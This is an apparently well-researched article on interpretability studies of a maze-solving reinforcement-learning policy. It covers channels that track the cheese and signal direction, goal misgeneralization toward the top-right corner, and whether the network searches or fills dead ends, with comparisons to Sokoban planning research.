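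Negative values also matter much more in Heist than they seem to in channel 55. Strongly negative regions marked the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and they rose toward zero as it collected each object. When the activations in three arms of the cross were set to zero, the agent always went to the fourth. Zero is within the normal range, so this is stronger evidence than the thesis's edits to single positions. Most of those edits had the same problem as +5.5, because they needed values above 99.9% of those that occur naturally.

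The comparison suggests that channels devoted to one target midway through a network may be specific to tasks with only one kind of target. In a more complicated agent, a search for a "key channel" beyond the earliest layers could fail even if later layers still represent the key. The thesis can't establish that the number of targets causes the difference, because its network was also much shallower, trained for about four times as many steps, and studied mostly at a single point in training.

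## Channels at the end of the network that signal a direction

The cheese-tracking channels mark where the cheese is, but the mouse also has to take the right corridor to reach it. Jan Betley found channels at the end of the convolutional layers that carry information about which way to go. He described them in July 2023 in *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a final project for the ARENA training programme in AI safety. Betley used the same network as Mini and colleagues, and their software, but looked for the parts that change when the correct move changes.

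### Two mazes that differ by one wall

Betley made two mazes that differ only in the position of one wall. To get the cheese, the mouse has to go up in one maze and right in the other. Only activations that differ between the two mazes could encode which way to go, and an activation is more likely to do so if the difference is large compared with how much it varies across random mazes.

Channel 121 stood out most in the last convolutional layer. The grids there have shrunk to 8×8, so the channel consists of 64 numbers. None is negative, because the layer ends by replacing negative values with zero. Their sum was 36.7 in the maze where the mouse had to go up and 1.9 in the maze where it had to go right.

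Turning both mazes by 90, 180 and 270 degrees gives three more pairs, so that each direction is correct in two of the eight mazes. These are the sums for channel 121 and for channel 21, which had the next largest effect:

| Way to the cheese | Channel 121 | Channel 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 36.7 and 35.3 | 0.0 and 0.6 |
| Right | 1.9 and 10.4 | 0.8 and 0.0 |
| Down | 6.1 and 1.4 | 34.5 and 28.3 |
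| Left | 1.7 and 2.4 | 22.8 and 32.1 |

Channel 121 is high only when the mouse has to go up, while channel 21 is high for both down and left. In the same comparison, channel 71 also signals up, 73 right, 112 left, and 17 and 123 down. Channel 7, which is different from the cheese-tracking channel 7 in an earlier layer, signals up or right. Betley checked only channels 121 and 73 on random mazes, so the labels of the others are based on eight images.

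The high values in channel 121 occur only around the mouse, whereas those in the cheese-tracking channels occur at the cheese, wherever the mouse is. Betley saw no other spatial pattern in channel 121 and so worked with the sum of its values.

### Strong signals inside and outside the training region

The next test used random 25×25 mazes, 1,000 with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares, as in training, and 1,000 with it elsewhere. Betley put the mouse on a random square from which it could legally move up. Without that condition, a channel that merely responded to an opening above the mouse would have seemed to signal the way to the cheese. High sums were still associated with the way to the cheese being up. In the training-like mazes, a sum above 30 meant that the way was almost certainly up, but in the other mazes it was a much less reliable sign.

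Betley then put the mouse on decision squares and kept only the cases with a sum above 30. A strong signal there can lead to either the cheese or the corner. The table gives the percentage of each kind of case, treating the mouse's most probable move as its choice.

| Channel and cheese position | Signal toward cheese, mouse follows | Signal toward corner, mouse follows | Signal toward cheese, mouse doesn't follow | Signal toward corner, mouse doesn't follow |
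|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121 (up), training region | 99.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 121 (up), elsewhere | 34.7 | 60.4 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| 73 (right), training region | 98 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 73 (right), elsewhere | 33 | 65 | 0 | 2 |

The mouse follows a strong signal at least 95% of the time in all four rows. The signal nearly always leads to the cheese when the cheese is in the training region, but it leads to the corner in more than 60% of cases when the cheese is elsewhere.

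The two channels gave such similar results that Betley triple-checked for a mistake. Reflecting a maze across the diagonal from bottom left to top right swaps up and right and leaves the start and the corner in place. The two directions are therefore equivalent in the task, but trained networks are rarely this symmetrical.

Betley warns against attributing the full contrast between training-like and other mazes to the position of the cheese. When the cheese is in the training region, the decision square is on average closer to both the cheese and the corner. The comparison doesn't control for this, so some of the drop may come from longer paths. The table also leaves out all junctions where the sum was 30 or less, so it doesn't show how often the way to the cheese was up while channel 121 stayed low.

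The farther the cheese was from the top-right corner, the less often channel 121 signalled the way to it. This matches the strongest predictor in the regressions. Channel 121 comes before the linear layer, so that layer can't be the only source of the preference for cheese near the corner. The retargeting experiments by Mini and colleagues indicated that part of the preference arises after the cheese-tracking channels. Together, these results suggest that at least some of it arises in the seven convolutional layers between those channels and channel 121. Convolutions can respond to the corner even though they apply the same filters everywhere, because the edge of the maze looks different from its interior.

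### Setting channel 121 to zero

A strong signal in channel 121 could accompany upward moves without causing them, so Betley set the channel to zero throughout 1,000 runs in mazes with the cheese exactly in the bottom-right corner. The mouse starts at the bottom left, so it rarely needs to go up, and a signal for up will often send it the wrong way. The mazes were 15×15 because the policy hardly ever reaches cheese in that corner of a 25×25 maze.

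The unmodified policy found the cheese in 40% of the mazes, and the modified policy found it in 52%. In 15.7% of the mazes only the modified policy succeeded, and in 3.5% only the original did. Both succeeded in 36.6% and both failed in 42.2%. (These add up to 98%, and Betley doesn't explain the missing 2%.) Randomness in the moves would favor each policy about equally often, so a split of 157 mazes to 35 is far too uneven to be explained by it.

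This edit also avoids the main problem with setting channel 55 to +5.5, since channel 121 is often close to zero in normal runs.

Betley concludes that high values in channel 121 cause the mouse to go up. That is probably right, but the experiment counted arrivals at the cheese, not upward moves, so anything that weakened the pull toward the top-right would have improved the result in these mazes. Betley doesn't report two tests that would strengthen the case. Zeroing channel 121 should make the mouse less successful when the cheese is in the top-left corner, and zeroing a channel for down, such as 123, should not help when the cheese is at the bottom right.

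The policy also doesn't depend on any one of these channels. Betley zeroed the sixteen that seemed most important for telling the original two mazes apart. The vector field changed a lot, but the mouse still went to the cheese. Betley took this to mean that the information is spread over many channels, but admitted that the test is a poor one. Some important channels never come near zero in normal runs. Channel 7, for example, ranges from about 20 to 55, so setting it to zero gives the later layers a value outside the range they normally receive.

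### Adding up the pushes

Betley hypothesizes from these results that many components in the network respond to different things in the image, and that each pushes for a particular move when it is active. Under this hypothesis, some components push along the path to the cheese and others along the path to the corner. The last layers add up these pushes, and the mouse takes the branch with the larger total.

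A commenter noted that shard theory describes essentially the same thing. Betley agreed, and said the post was written without shard theory in mind. The hypothesis fits the idea of a coalition of heuristics.

However, the fact that the last layers add up these channels is weak evidence for a coalition of shallow heuristics, because a linear layer always computes weighted sums of its inputs. If earlier layers had searched for a route and found one that starts by going up, the last layers would still receive that result as numbers and add them.

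Channels that push toward different targets at the same junction would be better evidence, but the published tables suggest that strong conflicts are rare, at least between channels 121 and 73. When both signals are strong (sums above 30), the mouse has to go against at least one of them, since it can't go up and right at once. With the cheese outside the training region, it went against channel 121 in 4.9% of that channel's strong cases and against channel 73 in about 2%. If the two channels give strong signals about equally often, at most about 7% of the strong signals in either channel can coincide with a strong signal in the other.

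So by the last convolutional layer, the network has usually settled on one direction. Weaker signals or other channels may still affect whether it favours the cheese or the corner, but much of that is probably decided earlier. The title of Betley's post speaks of localizing goal misgeneralization, which is true of these channels only in a limited sense. They show which way the network is about to send the mouse, but the reason it favours the corner lies earlier in the network. Betley comes close to saying this, and ends by asking why the components become active on the path to the top-right.

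### A possible leftover from early training

Betley suggests in a footnote, as a wild guess, that the network first learned to go to the top-right corner, which brings the mouse close to the cheese in every training maze, and only later learned to go to the cheese itself. Training stopped once the network succeeded nearly every time, and by then it may not have fully unlearned the old goal.

Later work on other maze networks makes this more plausible. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained convolutional networks to reach an object of a given shape and colour in 8×8 mazes. They then trained copies of these networks on a second object, producing 96 networks with two stages of training. To measure preferences, they put each network in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. Preferences for the shape or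 colour of the first object persisted after the second stage, even when the second object had neither.

When the two objects shared a feature, the networks' preference for it grew stronger, and they learned a weaker preference for what was new about the second object. On Betley's account, the corner would correspond to the shared feature, since going there helped both before and after the network learned to respond to cheese. The comparison is loose because Brown and Young changed which object earned the reward, whereas the maze policy earned its reward in the same way throughout training, and because a place in the maze is a different kind of feature from a colour. Copies of the network saved during training could be used to test this guess directly. If it is right, strong signals in the early copies should lead to the corner even when the cheese is nearby down another branch.

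### How the network finds the corridor

Moving one wall changed the sum of channel 121 from 36.7 to 1.9. The move didn't change the straight-line distances between the mouse, the cheese and the corner, or the direction of the cheese, so a rule that used only those would give the same result in both mazes. The network must therefore use the walls to work out which corridor leads to a target, and it has done so by the last convolutional layer.

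The pair of mazes isn't enough to support this conclusion. If the wall were right next to the mouse, the change might mean only that the way up was blocked. The decision squares are better evidence, because both branches are open there, and in training-like mazes a strong signal almost always matched the branch with the cheese. But the cheese is often close to the junction in those mazes, so a rule that combined the cheese's direction with a few nearby walls might do well. The best evidence that the network can navigate long corridors is still its success in training.

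The maze generator makes the problem easier than it looks. Betley noticed that if rows and columns are numbered from zero, every square with two even coordinates is open and every square with two odd coordinates is a wall. In a 25×25 maze, this fixes 313 of the 625 squares. The remaining squares are correlated. For example, if (1, 0) and (2, 1) are walls, then (3, 0) must be open, since otherwise (2, 0) would be cut off from the rest of the maze. From a square with one odd coordinate, the mouse can move only along one axis, so all the junctions are on squares with two even coordinates. Betley wondered whether the network has separate circuits for squares with an odd row number and squares with an odd column number, and whether a channel with a clear meaning like "up" would exist if the mazes were less regular.

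Betley's study doesn't trace how the signal in channel 121 arises. The network might spread a signal outward from the target, fill in dead ends until one corridor remains, or recognise wall patterns that usually indicate the right direction. All three could produce the same sums in the last layer.

In the Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, the channels that signal a direction reveal little about the computation before them. Four channels, one for each direction, carry the next move at the agent's own square, much as channel 121 is active around the mouse. Four more spread that move across the whole grid for the final layers to use. Overwriting the first group produced the intended move in 98.9% of cases, and overwriting the second did so in 99.7%. Someone who looked only at these eight channels would find a simple signal for each direction, but not the route that the network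 had already built in its path channels.

Taufeeque and colleagues examined the filters between the path channels and found how that network builds its routes. Some filters extend a path by one square in the direction it is already going, and weaker ones make it turn. When they multiplied the strength of these filters by 1.4, a network trained only on 10×10 boards solved a 40×40 level, because it could now maintain longer paths. In the maze policy, the corresponding filters to examine are those between the cheese-tracking channels and channel 121.

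## Whether the evidence rules out search toward a target

People sometimes move from these findings to the claim that the maze policy does not search. In their March 2023 post, Mini and colleagues did not go that far. They inferred that the network had not learned a single misgeneralized goal, but a network with several goals could still search for a route to whichever one prevails. The stronger claim needs an argument like this:

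1. At the decision square, the policy's choice depends on straight-line distances as well as on path length.
2. A policy that searched for routes would choose by path length alone.
3. So the policy does not make this choice by searching.
4. If it searched at any other point, the studies of its activations would have found signs of that, and they have not.
5. So the policy does not search toward a target.

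The claim about straight-line distances is sound, mainly because of the distance from the cheese to the corner. The later steps in the argument are much weaker.

### Choosing a target and finding the way

The regressions cover one square per maze. On a long route the mouse also passes junctions where one way leads toward both the cheese and the corner and the other is a dead end. If there were ten of these, a mouse that guessed at random would get through without a wrong turn about once in a thousand attempts. The policy reaches the cheese in nearly every training maze, so it has some way of telling routes from dead ends. It could use that ability after picking its target by a crude rule.

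A policy that searches can still use straight-line distance. A*, a standard search algorithm, keeps a list of partial routes and always extends the one with the lowest g + h, where g is the number of steps taken so far and h is an estimate of the steps remaining. On a grid, h is often the straight-line distance to the target.

A* doesn't explain the policy's choices very well, though. If it runs to the end, it finds the cheese whatever the straight-line distance is. The distance could affect the outcome only if the search had to stop early. With path length held equal, A* would then tend to find the cheese more often when it is farther away in a straight line, but in the regressions the mouse reaches such cheese less often, if there is any effect at all. For example, take two mazes in which the cheese is six steps to the right of the junction by path, and a dead end leads off to the left.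 In the first maze, the cheese is two squares away behind a wall. The first square of the dead end scores 1 + 3 = 4, while the last squares before the cheese score 6, so A* explores some of the dead end first. In the second maze, the corridor is straight and the cheese is six squares away. The first square of the dead end now scores 1 + 7 = 8, so A* reaches the cheese without exploring the dead end.

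A search confined to a window around the mouse would miss cheese outside the window, so it would predict the right direction for the effect of the cheese's distance from the mouse. The much better supported effect, of the cheese's distance from the corner, could come from how the network values a target rather than from how it finds a route, as in the modified discounting model. The choice statistics therefore rule out a searcher with fixed values that chooses by path length alone, but other kinds of searcher remain possible.

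### Behaviour that training never shaped

In larger mazes, the cheese was always in the top-right region during training, so training never corrected a bad choice between distant cheese and the corner. A network could search competently and still make strange choices when the cheese is outside that region.

An agent's choice between objects can be quite arbitrary. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reports on more than 1,000 agents trained in a simplified version of the Procgen maze and tested over more than 10 million episodes. In the tests, agents chose between an object with the training goal's colour and one with its shape. The study attributes their preferences to which colour channel of the image they had learned to use to detect the goal. Retraining with only a different random seed could change the preference.

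Arbitrary preferences can still be orderly. For each of their networks, Brown and Young gave every object a score, so that the difference between two scores is the log-odds of the network choosing one object over the other. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairings and used them to predict the rest, identifying the preferred object 89.7% of the time, although nothing in training required consistent preferences between objects. Regular patterns in the maze policy's choices are therefore poor evidence about the mechanism behind them, because many mechanisms, with or without search, would produce such patterns.

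### What a failure to find search is worth

Researchers have labelled only 11 of the 128 channels midway through the network and a handful in the last convolutional layer. Nobody has traced the computation between these two sets of channels.

This kind of sampling could easily miss a plan, as the Sokoban network shows. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of its hidden state and could label 75. Anyone who had found only the eight that mark targets and other objects would have missed the routes stored in other channels.

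Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that the maze policy searches, and that the published studies had a one-in-ten chance of revealing search if it were there. The fact that the studies found no search should lower the estimate only to about 47%. One can dispute the one-in-ten figure, but it would have to be much higher for the lack of evidence to lower the estimate substantially. Few of the experiments looked for routes.

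### The case against search in this network

Turner's more direct reason for doubting search was that it seemed very awkward to represent in deep convolutional networks. In the comments on the follow-up statistics post, a reader asked whether a larger network, a different architecture or more training could produce an explicit path-finding algorithm such as A*. Turner thought this was basically ruled out "unless you change the architecture quite a bit".

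Turner did not elaborate, but A* illustrates the difficulty. It has to keep a list of partial routes, find the best one anywhere in the maze, and extend it, whereas a convolutional layer applies the same small operation everywhere at once. A* also repeats these steps as often as the maze requires, but the network has a fixed number of layers. A computation that advanced one square per layer would cover only fifteen squares, although pooling lets later layers take in several squares at a time.

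This is a good argument against A* but a weaker one against search in general. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* mainly studies a recurrent network, but it also reports evidence that a ResNet agent plans in Sokoban. Like the maze policy, a ResNet is a feed-forward convolutional network with residual connections, so Turner's remark is probably too strong as a claim about what such networks can learn. However, the Sokoban boards were 8×8, and routes through a 25×25 maze can be much longer.

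In early 2023, after the team had finished its first phase of experiments but before it had published anything, TurnTrout (Turner's online name) asked readers of *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* to put probabilities on what the project would find. One possibility was that the network has a "single mesa objective", meaning one objective of its own, which it "plans" over in some reasonable sense. The alternatives were several contextually activated goals, or something weirder than either.

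Five people publicly gave probabilities for the single objective: 0.5%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 80%. One of those who said 10% had already talked to the team about its results. The person who said 80% mentioned recent work on a network for Heist, another Procgen game, and may have answered later than the others.

Four of the five forecasts were low, but the item combined planning with having a single objective, so a low forecast could reflect doubt about either. One forecaster at 10% guessed that the network divides the maze into patches, works out which points on the edge of each patch connect, and merges the patches until it finds which way leads to the cheese. The forecaster at 0.5% expected signals to spread from both the cheese and the mouse, alongside a separate heuristic for going to the top-right. Both expected the network to compute routes from the walls. Another forecaster at 10% did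 expect something shallow, with some filters that push the mouse away from the bottom left and toward the top-right, and others that make it less likely to walk into obstacles. The forecasts are decent evidence that informed people doubted a single goal, but they are hardly evidence about search, and they record expectations rather than measurements.

### Whether the network was too weak or too narrowly trained

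The reader who asked about path-finding algorithms thought the network was too weak to teach much about smarter agents. The reader suggested that a stronger network might learn to find paths explicitly, and that its success rate might then jump. Turner replied that the network was plenty strong for its task and had seemed very capable even before the experiments. Turner would sooner blame the simplicity of the training task than the size of the network.

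To test this, the reader proposed training DreamerV3 on the same mazes. DreamerV3 is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a model of the environment together with one network that estimates value and another that chooses actions. The reader predicted that it would learn faster and find the cheese more often than the 69% of test mazes reported for the maze policy, and offered a bet or a small bounty. The two then gave their expectations:

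| DreamerV3's success in test mazes | The reader | Turner |
|---|---|---|
| More than 69% | expected | no more surprising than a lower rate |
| More than 90% | even odds | somewhat surprising |
| More than 99% | about 20% likely | very surprising |

Nobody appears to have published the result of such a run. The result would be evidence about how the choice of target depends on the training algorithm, but not about search. A high success rate could come from better heuristics, and as the reader explained, DreamerV3 doesn't run a tree search when it chooses a move either.

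Comparing two networks that Langosco and colleagues trained gives a partial answer. The n=15 network has the same architecture as the n=5 network but finds the cheese far more often, so network size can't explain the n=5 network's lower success rate. The difference came from the range of cheese positions in training.

The narrow range of cheese positions used for n=5 is a serious objection to drawing general lessons from how the policy chooses its target. It matters less for whether the policy uses search. The cheese was always in the same region, but the walls differed across 100,000 mazes, and the mouse had to cross most of each one to earn its reward. Training therefore rewarded finding routes about as much as it would have with the cheese placed anywhere in the maze. If a network like this tends to learn search when it has to solve many different mazes, the maze policy is a reasonable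 place to look for it.

### Dead-end filling

A network can also solve a maze without search or shallow rules. The simplest method is dead-end filling. The algorithm fills in every open square that has only one open neighbour, unless it is the start or the target, and repeats this until no such squares remain. In a maze without loops, the squares still open are the route.

In this 5×5 maze, M is the mouse, C is the cheese and # is a wall. Each number gives the round in which the algorithm fills that square, and the dots are squares it never fills:

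```
1 # 1 2 3
2 # # # 4
. . . 6 5
. # . # #
M # . . C
```

In round 1, two squares in the top row each have only one open neighbour, so the algorithm fills them. That turns the squares next to them into dead ends, which the algorithm fills in round 2. The shorter branch is now gone, but the other takes until round 6 to fill because it runs through the top-right corner and back to the centre of the maze. The mouse then has only one way to go from each square and reaches the cheese in eight steps.

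To decide whether to fill a square, the algorithm needs only that square and its four neighbours, which suits a convolutional layer well. It never records, measures or compares routes.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who later worked on the Sokoban network, found something similar in February 2023. He trained a recurrent convolutional network, which applies the same layers repeatedly, to paint the path between two points in 9×9 mazes. He then ran it on a 33×33 maze and plotted its output over 40 iterations. In the plots, the network seemed to mark dead ends as negative and the two endpoints as positive, and to spread both marks along the corridors. At an intersection, the marks stopped until they had arrived from all but one of the corridors. A mark then continued down the remaining corridor, positive if one of the arriving marks was positive and negative otherwise. This account is based on the network's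 outputs for a single test maze, not on its weights.

Garriga-Alonso still calls the network "technically a learned optimizer", because it can connect any two points. But he thinks its range of goals is too limited for it to be much use in studying more capable optimizers.

By the definition used so far, dead-end filling is not search, because it doesn't generate candidate routes, evaluate them or pick one. It does represent a target, since moving C changes which square the algorithm protects and which route survives. Strictly, it counts as a heuristic because it gets from the scene to an action without comparing routes, but that is an odd label for a method that takes every relevant wall into account and never fails in a loop-free maze. Evidence that a method doesn't search is therefore not evidence that it is shallow.

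Dead-end filling would also produce some of the signs that might be taken as evidence of search. The filled squares carry information about branches the mouse doesn't take. Closing or opening a wall changes which squares the algorithm fills, and editing those marks could send the mouse the wrong way. To distinguish search from dead-end filling, an experimenter would need to find at least two candidate routes in the activations and see them compete.

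Suppose the algorithm protects the top-right corner as well as the cheese. It now fills only four squares and leaves a fork at the centre of the maze, with the cheese four steps along one branch and the corner four steps along the other. Dead-end filling doesn't determine which branch to take, so another mechanism has to. The fork is the decision square, the only place where the regressions measured the policy's choice.

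If a rule about how far the cheese is from the corner determines which way the policy goes at the fork, there is no search. But suppose that a signal spreads along the corridors from each target, weakening with every step, and the policy follows the stronger signal at the fork. A signal that lost a tenth of its strength per step would have 35% left after 10 steps and 1.5% after 40, so path length would affect the choice much as it does in the discounting model. The network would then be comparing two open branches, which would barely qualify as search. Both versions would find routes equally well, and existing experiments don't distinguish them. No one has yet shown that the maze policy fills dead ends at all.

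### What positive evidence looks like

The Sokoban studies show what a convincing case for search requires. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* counts an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

For the first, the researchers trained linear probes to predict, from the agent's activations at each square, whether it would later step onto that square and from which side, and whether it would push a box off that square and in which direction. These probes did far better than similar probes given the raw board.

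The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is more qualitative. In some levels, the probes showed the agent planning an obvious route, dropping it when it turned out to be blocked, and forming a longer one. The researchers also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it fifteen extra rounds of computation. Over those rounds, the plans read from its activations matched its later behaviour more and more closely.

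To test whether the agent acts on its plans, they built 200 levels in which it could reach the boxes by a short or a long route. Normally it took the short one. They edited its activations to mark squares on the short route as ones it would never step on, and to point it toward the start of the long route. Depending on the layer edited, the agent took the long route and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, compared with roughly 30% for random edits of similar size. In a matching test with routes for boxes, the edits succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits.

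Taufeeque and colleagues (ICLR 2026) explain how the same type of network extends paths, prunes blocked ones and chooses between those that remain. Choosing between paths matters most for the definition of search. In one level, a box can reach its target equally well by going right and then down, or down and then right. Both routes are present in the activations at first, but channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square, so the slightly stronger route soon eliminates the other. When the researchers disabled the filters that produce this suppression, both routes remained.

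The network generates several candidate routes and selects one, which dead-end filling does not do. Its evaluation is less explicit than that of A*, because the path channels do not encode how long a route is. Shorter routes tend to win because the network extends all routes at the same rate and the shorter ones connect first. The researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. A preference for short paths therefore does not prove that this network or the maze policy computes path length.

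Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their Sokoban network pursues a learned goal through internal planning. They found the same kinds of channels and filters in four other networks trained from different random seeds. This is strong evidence for planning in Sokoban, but it doesn't transfer to the maze policy. The Sokoban network has a memory, and mistakes have more serious consequences in its puzzles, because a badly pushed box can make a level unsolvable, while a mouse that takes a wrong turn can walk back.

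### Which of these tests people have tried on the maze policy

No reanalysis of the maze policy seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent studies train new networks, as Brown and Young did, or examine other games. *Exploring shard-like behavior*, from 2024, does not examine how the network finds routes. The record therefore still consists mostly of the 2023 experiments:

| Test | Status for the maze policy |
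|---|---|
| Overwrite the position of the target | Done; the mouse often goes to the new position |
| Move a wall and look for a change in the activations | Done for one pair of mazes and its rotations; direction signals in the last convolutional layer change |
| Read future moves from the activations at distant squares | No published attempt |
| Erase or rewrite a stored route | No published attempt; nobody has identified such a route |
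| Find two candidate routes that compete | No published attempt |
| Trace the filters from the target's marker to the direction signals | No published attempt |
| Allow extra time to compute | Cannot work; the network has no memory |

While the mouse stands still, the image doesn't change, so the network would only repeat the same computation. The closest substitute is to compare successive layers within one forward pass, where a plan might form gradually, as it does over time in the Sokoban network.

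The easiest first experiment would be to read the route from the activations. One probe would use the activations for part of the maze to predict whether the squares there lie on the mouse's route, and a second would use the raw image of the same part. If only the activation probe succeeded at squares far from both the mouse and the cheese, the network would very probably be computing the route. To distinguish search from dead-end filling, the experimenter could then repeat the test at each layer in mazes with a decision square. If the network fills dead ends and treats only the cheese as a target, the branch to the corner should disappear from its far end inward over successive layers. If the network compares the two routes, both should be present at some layer, and strengthening the representation of the route it would otherwise reject should make the mouse take that route.

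One of the forecasters suggested a behavioural test that involves building a maze with two long branches that both end in the top-right, then moving the cheese from one to the other. The cheese would stay close to the corner and move only a short straight-line distance, so the usual distance measures would give almost no information about which branch to take. A policy that followed the walls all the way to the cheese should switch branches, while one that relied on the cheese's general direction and a few nearby walls should often choose the wrong branch. The test would show whether the policy's route-finding is shallow, though it would not distinguish search from dead-end filling. It requires only a maze editor and the original network.
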